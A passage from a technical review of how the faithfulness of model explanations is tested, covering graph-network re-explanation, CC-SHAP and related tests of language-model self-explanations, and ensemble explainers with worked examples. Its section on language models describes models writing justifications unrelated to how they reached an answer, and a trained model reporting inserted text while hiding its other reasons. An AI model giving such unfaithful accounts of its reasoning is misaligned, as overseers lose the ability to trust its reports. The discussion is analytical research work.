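A second version masks the model instead of the image. It is related to the parameter randomisation test but sets groups of weights to zero. In a convolutional layer, a group is all the weights that produce one output channel, the grid of responses from a single filter. In a fully connected layer, it is all the weights leaving one input unit. For each layer, Tan applied 10,000 random masks to these groups, calculated the two totals for every group and correlated them, then averaged the correlations over the layers.

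On MNIST, Integrated Gradients scored 0.32, Guided Backpropagation 0.29 and Grad-CAM 0.14. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients fell to about 0.07 and Guided Backpropagation to about 0.02. Convolutional layers scored much better than fully connected ones. Tan thinks the way the test groups the weights may partly explain this, because units in a fully connected layer depend heavily on one another and removing one group can disrupt the rest.

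Another weakness is the experiments' masking rate of 80%, which leaves little of an image visible. Tan acknowledges that the model may behave strangely on such inputs. Tan also says that the rate makes little difference within a sensible range, but found in the supplement that rates of 20% to 60% worked best on MNIST and that low rates often worked better on more complex images. The test is also slow, taking about 46 seconds on ResNet-18 for the image version and 187 seconds per layer for the parameter version. Tan left out LIME and similar explainers because they need many model runs of their own.

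Finally, Tan compared the scores with people's opinions. Twenty-one participants saw ImageNet photographs with explanations of the predictions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They rated each explanation from 0 (almost no information) to 10 (a full understanding of why the model made its prediction). Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did relatively well on both the ratings and Sensitivity Consistency, while the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT did poorly on both.

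Tan takes this as a sign that the score agrees to some extent with human intuition. But the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the agreement covers only five explainers on one model. DeepLIFT, which did poorly here, had the highest Sensitivity Consistency on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM did little better than chance.

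## Checking whether a model reproduces its own explanation

In the tests so far, the evaluator chooses the noise, the hidden patches or the random seed. In *re-explanation*, the explanation itself determines which parts of the input change. The evaluator keeps the parts that the explainer marked as important, weakens the rest and runs the explainer again. If the first explanation identified what the model relied on, the second should look much the same.

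Researchers have developed this test mainly for models that classify graphs. A graph is a set of *nodes* joined by *edges*, such as the atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them. A *graph neural network* (GNN) describes each node with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes, so that the list reflects the node's surroundings. It then combines the lists to classify the whole graph, for example to label a molecule as toxic or harmless.

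A *self-interpretable* GNN has a built-in explainer that gives every edge a score from 0 to 1. These scores form a *mask*. The network multiplies each edge's influence by its score and bases its prediction on the masked graph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these networks and found that this design does not guarantee faithful explanations. Faithfulness varied widely between datasets.

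If G is the graph and h is the explainer, re-explanation computes

M₁ = h(G), G_s = G ⊙ M₁, M₂ = h(G_s)

where ⊙ means multiplying each edge by its score. The usual measure of inconsistency is the average absolute difference between M₁ and M₂. Suppose a molecule has four bonds, and only A and B matter to the prediction.

| Bond | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
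| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The average change is 0.13, nearly all of it from bond C, which does not matter.

### Does consistency guarantee faithfulness?

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that faithfulness is "intrinsically tied" to self-consistency. They count an explanation as faithful if the network makes the same prediction from the masked graph as from the original, f(G_s) = f(G). Tai and colleagues write the connection as

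f(G_s) = f(G) ⟹ h(G) = h(G_s)

and then train networks to satisfy the right-hand side in order to achieve the left-hand side. This uses the arrow backwards. The arrow is also wrong as written, because a prediction can stay the same while the explanation changes, as it would in the example if the classifier ignored bond C. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, published results that amount to a counterexample. On a set of artificial graphs called BA-2MOTIFS, a network called GSAT predicted the same class from every masked graph as from the original, yet some of its edge scores changed on the second pass.

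The reverse direction, which the training needs, holds up better. Most self-interpretable GNNs make their prediction from the masked graph alone. If the second mask is identical to the first and the network applies it to the original graph, the two predictions have to be identical as well. (If the network applied the second mask on top of the first, a score of 0.5 would become 0.25, and the guarantee would fail.)

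However, this kind of faithfulness is easy to achieve. If every edge has a score of 1, the masked graph is the original graph, and the second pass repeats the first. The explanation is perfectly consistent and preserves every prediction, but it does not show which edges mattered.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) sets a higher standard by requiring a faithful explanation to be both *sufficient* and *necessary*. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if changing the explanation alters the prediction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and a network classifies any molecule with at least one as toxic. An explanation that highlights only one group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other group would keep the prediction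 the same, so its score is zero. Re-explanation could easily return the same group again and miss the problem.

Some explanations preserve a model's prediction but are unrelated to the reasons for it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many self-interpretable GNNs can be as accurate as possible while producing such explanations. For example, an explainer could work out the class from the whole graph, then keep an irrelevant edge P for toxic molecules and another irrelevant edge Q for harmless ones. The classifier would only have to check which edge was left. Running the explainer again on the explanation containing P would still return P if the explainer had learned to keep P whenever little else remained.

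Comparing predictions before and after masking often fails to reject these explanations. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, Azzolin and colleagues found that this check rejected 21% to 70% of them, depending on the network. Their own measure rejected 94% to 97% on MUTAG, but only 48% to 62% on two of the other three datasets.

### Training a network to be consistent

Tai and colleagues first train a network in the usual way. To train for self-consistency, they then freeze the part that computes the node descriptions and adjust the explainer and classifier with an extra penalty equal to the difference between the two masks.

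The follow-up by Tai and colleagues reports results for GAT, a network with no penalty for large explanations, on a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It also gives *Fidelity⁻*, the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when the network receives only the explanation, so lower is better.

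| Version of GAT | AUC | Fidelity⁻ | Average edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 0.37% | 0.89 |
| With self-consistency training | 81.8% | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| With self-consistency training and a size penalty | 98.3% | 0.61% | 0.10 |

Training for self-consistency alone pushed nearly every edge score to 1, which is the trivial solution described earlier. Fidelity⁻ became perfect, but agreement with the known important edges fell by ten percentage points.

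Adding a penalty for large explanations stopped the explainer from keeping everything and raised the AUC well above its original level. Self-consistency training also raised the AUC of SMGNN and GSAT, which restrict their explanations from the start, or left it unchanged on all four datasets in the study. Consistency therefore seems to be a useful training target only when something else prevents the explainer from keeping everything.

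### Why only some edges change

The network's parameters are the same on both passes, so any difference must come from the masking. An explainer scores an edge using the descriptions of the two nodes it joins, and those descriptions depend on the surrounding edges. When the mask weakens some of these edges, the descriptions change, and the score can change with them.

Yet in tests of four kinds of network on BA-2MOTIFS, the changes mainly affected edges known to be unimportant, and only some of those. Tai and colleagues suggest that this is because there are three kinds of edge. The first kind has features that give it a high score whatever surrounds it, and the second has features that give it a low score whatever surrounds it. The third has no such features, so its score depends on its surroundings. Important edges should normally be of the first kind, because the network needs them for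 its predictions.

This hypothesis fits the results but is hard to test directly. Nobody can look up an edge's type in the network's parameters, and Tai and colleagues infer it from the same stability the type is supposed to explain. They acknowledge their analysis is not a rigorous causal proof.

The hypothesis suggests why a strong penalty on explanation size makes important edges unstable too. The penalty limits the total score across edges. Suppose a graph has 20 edges, five of them important. If the total is limited to 8, all five can score 0.95, which leaves 3.25 for the other fifteen. If it is limited to 4, the five can't all score 0.95, so the network has to lower some of their scores, which may then depend on the surroundings.

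Tai and colleagues tested this on SMGNN by increasing the weight of its size penalty, β. For each edge, they compared the change in its score with the average change among its neighbours. With a small β, these changes were more closely correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones. The correlation for important edges rose with β, and at β = 1 it could exceed the correlation for unimportant ones. Accuracy fell from 95–97% to about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. An unstable edge in a heavily penalised network may therefore be one that the prediction depends on.

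Their mathematical result about the size limit adds little to this. It gives a total that is large enough to satisfy the limit with probability q, and allows each context-dependent edge a score of

c = μ + ½√(q/(1 − q))

where μ is the average score of such edges. For μ = 0.5 and a probability of 90%, c is 2, although no edge can score more than 1.

### Lowering the scores of unstable edges

If unstable edges are usually unimportant, lowering their scores should improve the explanation. *Self-Denoising*, the method that Tai and colleagues propose, does this without any retraining. If an edge scores m₁ on the first pass and m₂ on the second, its corrected score is

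m̃ = max( 0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) × m₁ )

where η sets the strength of the correction. In the four-bond example, with η = 1, bond C falls from 0.80 to (1 − 0.50) × 0.80 = 0.40. Bond B falls only from 0.70 to 0.686, so it now ranks above C, as it should. Any η above about 0.26 would be enough to reverse their order.

The correction can only lower a score. If the explainer gave an important bond 0.2 on the first pass and 0.9 on the second, the corrected score would be 0.06, making the explanation worse. A bond with the same wrong score on both passes keeps that score, so Self-Denoising would leave the output of a constant explainer unchanged.

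Tai and colleagues applied the correction to four kinds of network on four datasets, one artificial and three of real molecules. In their main experiments, the AUC improved in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was for GAT on BENZENE, where the AUC rose from 83.5% to 87.4%. Many of the other gains were tiny, since several networks already scored above 98%. When they repeated the experiments with two other designs for the part that computes node descriptions, GSAT's AUC on BA-2MOTIFS fell by 0.04 percentage points or less.

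Fidelity⁻ gave mixed results, improving from 2.07% to 1.12% for SMGNN on BENZENE but worsening from 0.37% to 1.22% for GAT on the mutation dataset. Tai and colleagues give two reasons to trust the AUC more: the corrected masks differ from those the classifier saw in training, which may disrupt its predictions, and Fidelity⁻ gives better scores to explanations that keep too many edges. The case of GAT with every score near 1 supports the second reason.

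But the AUC measures faithfulness only if the edges labelled as important are the ones the network uses. Tai and colleagues describe AUC as a measure of plausibility, though they add that earlier work checked the labels on these datasets against the networks' reasoning. If that check was sound, the 16 improvements are good evidence that unstable scores are less likely to be correct in these networks.

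Choosing η is a compromise, because a strong correction also lowers important edges that are slightly unstable. Tai and colleagues retrain only the classifier for ten passes through the data and pick the η with the best validation accuracy. They also report that 0.5 or 1 works well without this search. With the retrained classifier, accuracy improved in all 16 combinations, by up to 8 points, although some of this may come from the extra training.

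### Comparison with an ensemble of networks

The same research group had already found another way to identify doubtful edges. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why networks trained from different seeds give different explanations. They attribute this to weak limits on explanation size, which let each network give high scores to edges it doesn't need. Their remedy, *Explanation Ensemble*, combines the explanations of several networks so that edges the networks score differently count for less.

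An ensemble of five networks requires training four extra ones, which increases computation by about 400%. Self-Denoising increases it by 4% to 6%. This figure presumably includes more than the time needed to explain one graph, since a second pass through the explainer should add much more than 6% to that time. Either way, Self-Denoising takes much less computation than the ensemble because it doesn't require training another network.

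Self-Denoising also uses only the network that makes the decision, whereas an ensemble can suppress an edge that only this network relies on. In the experiments, applying Self-Denoising before the ensemble generally worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to catch partly different errors. Neither can catch an error that every network repeats on every pass.

### Written explanations from language models

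Self-interpretable GNNs have to base their predictions on their explanations, but a language model can answer a question and then write a justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Researchers have devised many tests for the faithfulness of these written explanations. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that the tests measure self-consistency instead.

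One test, Counterfactual Edits, inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. Other tests apply to *chain-of-thought* explanations, which the model writes before its answer. For example, the evaluator might add a mistake to the reasoning and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

These tests compare a model's outputs with one another, without examining the process that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model could use different parameters to produce an answer and to justify it, and still give consistent outputs. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

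One study ran eight of the tests on 11 language models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks, to see whether the tests at least agree with each other. For one model on one task, the faithfulness scores ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, the weakest model, shows how this can happen. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it hardly ever changed its answer when the evaluators altered its reasoning or suggested a wrong answer.

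| Test | Result that counts as faithful | GPT-2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a wrong answer | Answer stays the same, or explanation mentions the suggestion | 100% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | Answer stays the same | 100% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | Answer changes | 0% |
| Cut the reasoning short | Answer changes | 0% |

The disagreement shows that the tests can't all be good measures of the same thing. Whether any of them measures faithfulness depends on what faithfulness requires. If a faithful explanation has to describe the model's internal computation, comparing outputs can't show that an explanation is faithful. If it only has to identify which parts of the input affected the answer, inserting a word and observing the result is direct evidence, much as removing a feature is for an attribution. By either standard, an explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a word that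 changed the model's answer.

### How CC-SHAP compares an answer with its explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank also introduce their own measure, *CC-SHAP*, which does not require editing the input. It uses SHAP to attribute both the answer and the explanation to the words of the question, then compares the two attributions. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which may be parts of words.)

The first step is to estimate φⱼ, the contribution of each input word j to the answer. Dividing by the total size of the contributions gives a ratio between −1 and 1:

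rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

CC-SHAP calculates these ratios for each word of the explanation and averages them. The score is the cosine similarity between these averages and the ratios for the answer. It is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the input has three words, and their ratios for the answer are (0.6, 0.2, −0.2). The explanation has two words, with ratios of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which average (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The cosine similarity is

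(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.663 × 0.678) ≈ 0.62

The answer depended mostly on the first word and the explanation mostly on the second, so the score is well below 1.

On the three tasks that Parcalabescu and Frank report in most detail, average CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. Models trained for chat usually scored higher than the versions without that training, except in the Falcon family. Repeated runs gave almost the same CC-SHAP scores, while results from the other tests varied a lot. CC-SHAP is slow, taking about four minutes per example.

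CC-SHAP takes no account of what the explanation means. "The applicant was rejected because of a low income" and "The applicant was rejected despite a low income" might get the same score, because the model could draw on the same words of the application in the same proportions to write either one. A faithful explanation can also score badly, because writing a clear sentence may depend on words that had little effect on the decision.

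When a model explains an answer it has already given, that answer is part of its input. CC-SHAP leaves the answer out and rescales the contributions of the question's words to a total size of 1. A model could therefore base its explanation almost entirely on the answer and still get a high score, as long as the question's small remaining influence was split among its words in about the same proportions as when the model produced the answer. The score also depends on SHAP, so any errors in SHAP's attributions affect it.

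### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still call these tests measures of faithfulness. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of compressed models, lists CC-SHAP among its faithfulness metrics while describing it as a measure of self-consistency.

Under Counterfactual Edits, a model that repeated the entire question in every explanation would never fail, because it would always mention the inserted word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a score called phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80, the correlation is about 0.42. A model that mentions every insertion does not score well, because its mentions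 don't vary with whether the answer changed.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that the larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on every measure they considered. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no trend in faithfulness with model size, but they tested only 11 models and did not rule out a trend.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the same idea into a training reward. A model earns the reward by mentioning an inserted factor if and only if that factor changed its decision, which discourages it from simply mentioning everything. The model might still learn to spot and report inserted text without reporting more of its other reasons.

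*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. One reason is that small changes in wording can affect these models. Tests that edit the input rarely measure this sensitivity separately, so an effect of the wording may look like the influence of the inserted content. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate.

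The most direct reply is an experiment that uses explanations known to be correct, which Parcalabescu and Frank had considered unobtainable. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits the facts stored in a model to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because she is a researcher, and the other because she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, and a test that scores at random would do so half the time.

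For explanations given after the answer, CC-SHAP chose correctly in the following shares of cases.

| Task | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Completing analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.475 | 0.560 |

Most of these results are close to chance. The exception, 0.898, comes from the analogy task, where the edits were least reliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, and on the analogies it did so less than half the time. On fact-checking, where the edits worked almost perfectly, CC-SHAP was only slightly better than chance.

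Counterfactual Edits scored 0.000 on every task, but these scores exaggerate how poorly it performed. The test gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, so the two explanations often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a wrong choice. If ties earned half a point, a test that always gave both explanations the same result would score 0.5.

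## Turning consistency scores into ensemble weights

A lender that runs LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the same loan decision may get three different lists of reasons. It can choose one explainer or combine them into an *ensemble explanation*, a weighted average of their attributions:

φ_ens(x) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x), where the weights wₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1

Here, several explainers explain one model, whereas Explanation Ensemble, the method for graphs, combines explanations of several networks. Ideally, the most faithful explainer would get the most weight. Some researchers set the weights by self-consistency instead, because it can be measured without knowing the correct explanations.

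### Weights from stability and cross-model consistency

Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, score each explainer on several measures, add up the scores and use the totals as weights. Explainers produce numbers of different sizes, so the attributions need scaling before they are combined. For images, they divide each explanation by its largest absolute value. In their general method, they subtract the explainer's smallest attribution and divide by the range. This second scaling distorts explanations with negative entries. For example, (3, 0, −3) becomes (1, 0.5, 0), so a feature with no effect gets 0.5, and the feature that counted most strongly against the prediction gets 0.

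They then calculate two self-consistency scores, for both of which higher is meant to be better:

Consistency = 1 / (1 + max over models a and b of ‖φᵃ(x) − φᵇ(x)‖₂)

Stability = max over neighbours x′ of ‖x′ − x‖₂ / (1 + ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂)

Another score, AUCx, measures how much accuracy the model loses when noise mainly affects the features that the explainer ranked as unimportant. If Mᵢₖ is explainer k's result on score i, vᵢ is the importance that the user gives that score, and γₖ is the scaling factor, the ensemble is

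ESₖ = Σᵢ vᵢ Mᵢₖ

φ_ens = Σₖ ESₖ γₖ φₖ / Σₖ ESₖ

The printed stability formula has a mistake. Bobek and colleagues adapted it from the Lipschitz estimate, which scores an explanation by its worst neighbour. They inverted the ratio but kept the maximum, so their formula uses the best neighbour. Suppose two neighbours are each 0.1 away from the input, and the explanation stays the same at one but moves by 9 at the other. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.01, and the formula returns 0.1, the same score a perfectly stable explainer would get. Taking the minimum would return 0.01.

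The scores are also hard to add. Stability cannot exceed the radius of the neighbourhood, while consistency can reach 1. With a radius of 0.1, a user who gave stability an importance of 0.8 and consistency an importance of 0.1 would get at most 0.08 from stability but up to 0.1 from consistency. Lower AUCx is better, so it has to be inverted before it is added to the other scores.

Bobek and colleagues first combined LIME and SHAP on a small artificial dataset. Giving most of the importance to consistency made the ensemble more consistent. Giving most of it to stability made some explanations more stable than SHAP's, but overall stability was about the same as SHAP's or worse.

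They warn that combining stable explainers does not guarantee a stable ensemble. The reason is that the weights can change from one input to the next. With fixed weights, the ensemble can't move further than its components do on average:

‖φ_ens(x′) − φ_ens(x)‖ ≤ Σₖ wₖ ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x)‖

Weights that vary by input can change an ensemble's output even when its explainers' outputs stay the same. Suppose one explainer always returns (1,0) and another always returns (0,1). If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at one input and 0.4 and 0.6 at its neighbour, perhaps because their cross-model consistency differs between the two inputs, the ensemble's output moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6).

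For a second demonstration, on photographs of facial expressions, they replaced both formulas with averages of a simpler *similarity* score. If an image has S segments,

Sim = 1 − (sum of the absolute differences between two scaled explanations) / S

Stability is the average similarity to the explanations of neighbouring images, and consistency is the average similarity to explanations from other models. This removes the problem with the maximum. However, the scores hardly varied from image to image, which Bobek and colleagues thought was because large areas of each face have almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose only 5 of 100 segments matter, and their attributions all drop from 1 to 0 when the image changes slightly. The similarity is still 0.95, even though the explanation no longer identifies any of the segments that matter. If it were combined with a perfectly stable explainer,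 it would get a weight of 0.49.

Bobek and colleagues report that the combined heatmaps often matched human intuition better than the separate ones. That is a judgement of plausibility.

In a companion paper, *Explanation-driven model stacking*, Bobek, Mozolewski and Nalepa (2021) applied similar scores to models instead of explainers. They combined five classifiers, choosing weights that made the mixture's SHAP explanations stable and consistent. The mixtures were 73% to 77% accurate, while the best single classifier reached 82%, although they say there was no need to compromise on accuracy. They also say the framework doesn't ensure that the explanations are correct.

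### A worked example

The loan model from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, uses postcode and income and ignores repayment history. An ensemble has two members, the correct explainer and the constant one. Stability is the only score, and the only neighbour of (1,1,1) is (1.1, 0.9, 1).

The correct attribution is (3, 1, 0) at the original input and (3.3, 0.9, 0) at the neighbour. Dividing each by its largest entry gives (1, 0.333, 0) and (1, 0.273, 0). The similarity is 1 − 0.061/3 = 0.980.

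| Explainer | Scaled explanation at (1,1,1) | At the neighbour | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0.333, 0) | (1, 0.273, 0) | 0.980 | 0.495 |
| Constant | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.505 |

The ensemble explanation is

0.495 × (1, 0.333, 0) + 0.505 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.495, 0.165, 0.505)

Repayment history ranks first, although it has no effect on the model. Equal weights would have tied it with postcode, but weighting by stability score put the wrong feature first.

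Adding cross-model consistency makes this worse. Suppose retraining produces g(x) = x₁ + 3x₂, for which the correct scaled attribution is (0.333, 1, 0). Its similarity to the explanation of f is 0.556, while the constant explainer again scores 1. If both scores count equally, the correct explainer's weight drops to 0.434.

Adding a second correct explainer only partly fixes the ranking. If Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return the correct attribution, the stability weights are 0.331, 0.331 and 0.338, and the ensemble is (0.662, 0.221, 0.338). Postcode now ranks first, but repayment history still ranks above income, so a lender that gave the applicant the top two reasons would get one wrong.

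### Plain and variance-adjusted averages

Averaging can help even without a score for each explainer, if their errors differ enough to cancel out. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each heatmap so that its values add up to 1, then take a plain average. They also prove a result about its error. Suppose there is a true explanation φ*, and let φ̄ be the average of J explainers. Then

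(1/J) Σₖ ‖φₖ − φ*‖² = ‖φ̄ − φ*‖² + (1/J) Σₖ ‖φₖ − φ̄‖²

The left side is the typical explainer's squared error. The last term is the disagreement among the explainers, which can't be negative, so the average is at least as close to the truth as a typical explainer.

The averaged explanation may still be much worse than the best single one. In the loan example, the scaled explanations are (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with squared errors of 0 and 1.625. Their average, (0.375, 0.125, 0.5), has an error of 0.406. That is half the mean of the two errors, 0.813, as the formula implies, but using the correct explainer alone would have given no error.

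Rieger and Hansen's other method divides each feature's average by the standard deviation of its attributions, σ, plus a constant ε:

φ_var = φ̄ / (σ + ε)

This lowers the scores of features that the explainers disagree about. In the loan example, each feature gets a positive attribution from only one explainer, so its average equals its standard deviation. If ε is close to zero, all three features score about 1, and the ensemble doesn't show which matters most. Rieger and Hansen avoid this by setting ε to ten times the average standard deviation, but this makes the adjustment slight. A feature with average disagreement scores only about 9% lower than one with the same average attribution and no disagreement.

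They tested both methods on ImageNet by removing segments of each picture in order of importance and measuring how quickly the output fell. Higher scores are better.

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Variance-adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
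| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain average matched or beat the best single explainer on every network, which the proof does not guarantee. It also works without knowing in advance which explainer suits a given network. The variance adjustment added at most half a point. On small greyscale images of digits and clothes, the benefit was less clear.

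Rieger and Hansen also tried to manipulate the explanations by making small changes to a photograph so that its heatmap would resemble another photograph's. The attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82 for single explainers, but only by 0.54 for an average of three, even though it targeted that average. An image that fooled one explainer tended not to fool the others. Averaging is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who wants to disguise a model's reasons, though it does not correct errors the explainers share.

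Averaging can also cancel out signed attributions. If three explainers give a feature v, v and −2v, the average is zero, although all three rate the feature as important. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which averages across both models and explainers, acknowledges this problem and leaves it for future work.

### Combining ranks instead of numbers

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, avoid the cancellation by combining ranks. Let rₗⱼ be the rank of feature j according to explainer l, ordered by the absolute size of the attributions aₗⱼ. The combined rank is

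Rⱼ = [ Σₗ wₗⱼ rₗⱼ / Σₗ wₗⱼ ] × (1 + 0.15 nⱼ), with wₗⱼ = σ(aₗ) / √( |āₗ| × |aₗⱼ| )

Here āₗ and σ(aₗ) are the average and standard deviation of explainer l's attributions, and nⱼ is the number of explainers that disagree about the sign. The most important feature has the lowest R. The weights come from the sizes of the attributions, not from stability. Small attributions get large weights, so an explainer's ranking of a feature counts heavily when the explainer gives that feature a near-zero attribution.

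In the loan example, this gives the right order. The formula can't handle zeros, so we replace them with 0.001, and tied features share a rank. The combined ranks are 2.46 for postcode, 2.48 for income and 2.95 for repayment history. The correct explainer's near-zero score for repayment history pushes it into last place. But the constant explainer's near-zero score for postcode hurts its rank almost as much, leaving it barely ahead of income, so one explainer that misses an important feature can push that feature far down the ranking.

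Vascotto and colleagues compared the rank ensemble with a plain average on eight tabular datasets, using DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They counted an explanation as robust if its average rank correlation with its neighbours' explanations was at least 0.8 and similar cases also scored that high. The plain average had more robust explanations on four datasets and the rank ensemble on three. On a breast cancer dataset, 100% of the plain average's explanations were robust, compared with 62% of the rank ensemble's. On ocean data, the figures were 53.5% and 79.1%. Neither method had any robust explanations on the mushroom dataset.

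They also checked whether explanations tend to be more robust when three different networks make the same prediction. The rank ensemble did better than the average on four of the seven datasets where they could check this, but for both methods the link was often no stronger than chance. In any case, agreement about a prediction does not show that the explanation lists the right features.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, go back to weighting explainers by quality, but use three criteria: stability, faithfulness and simplicity. They measure stability by fitting the explainer to a noisy copy of the training data and correlating the new ranking with the old one. To turn the scores into weights they borrow methods from decision theory. One of these, TOPSIS, imagines an ideal explainer with the best score on every criterion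 and a worst possible one with the lowest score on every criterion. If an explainer's distances from them are d⁺ and d⁻, its weight is

w = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

EDAS, the other reported method, measures each explainer's distance from the average explainer. Each feature then gets a score from each explainer equal to the inverse square of the rank that explainer gave it, and the ensemble takes the weighted sum of these scores.

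TOPSIS can turn small differences in score into large differences in weight. In the loan example, the correct explainer's stability is 0.980 and the constant explainer's is 1. With stability as the only criterion, TOPSIS treats the correct explainer as the worst possible one, so its weight is 0 and the constant explainer's is 1. The correct explainer scores 1 on faithfulness correlation and the constant explainer scores −0.76, so adding this criterion changes their weights to 0.99 and 0.01. In this example, including a measure of faithfulness matters more than how the scores are combined.

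The experiments used LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which looks for a rule that determines the prediction. The table gives each method's average rank with TOPSIS across ten German credit cases, where 1 is best.

| Method | Simplicity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

SHAP was more stable than the ensemble and about equally faithful. It also had the best average rank for stability in every other comparison, across five datasets. A user who cared only about stability would therefore do better with SHAP alone, although Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that their method makes explanations more robust. Their main aim was only to keep the ensemble from coming last on any criterion. They usually succeeded, but with EDAS the ensemble ranked last for faithfulness on one of the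 credit datasets. With only five or ten cases per dataset, most of the differences in faithfulness could be due to chance.

### Voting rules

Another option is to treat explainers as voters and features as candidates. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the ESANN conference in 2026, compared four voting rules:

- *Borda count* gives each feature points according to its rank on each ballot and adds them up.
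- *Reciprocal Rank Fusion* adds up reciprocals of the ranks, so high places count for more.
- *Kemeny–Young* looks for the order that contradicts the ballots on the fewest pairs of features.
- The *Schulze method* compares features in pairs, and also counts indirect wins, where one feature beats a second that beats a third.

In the loan example, the correct explainer ranks postcode first, income second and repayment history third. The constant explainer ranks repayment history first and ties the other two at 2.5. The ranks add up to 3.5 for postcode, 4 for repayment history and 4.5 for income, so Borda count puts repayment history, the ignored feature, second.

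The theory behind these rules assumes that there is a true ranking π* and that each explainer's ranking π is a noisy copy of it:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp( −γ d(π, π*) )

where d is the distance between two rankings and γ sets how quickly larger errors become less likely. The theory also assumes that the explainers make their errors independently. That is doubtful when they all use the same model's gradients, but Xu and colleagues found that it made little difference in practice. In their tests, the shape of the noise mattered much more.

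They ran ten explainers on each image and combined either all of them or a selection that fitted the noise formula. The table shows accuracy after masking the 20 most important patches of each image, so lower is better.

| Voting rule | ImageNet, all explainers | ImageNet, selected | Skin images, all explainers | Skin images, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
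| Reciprocal Rank Fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

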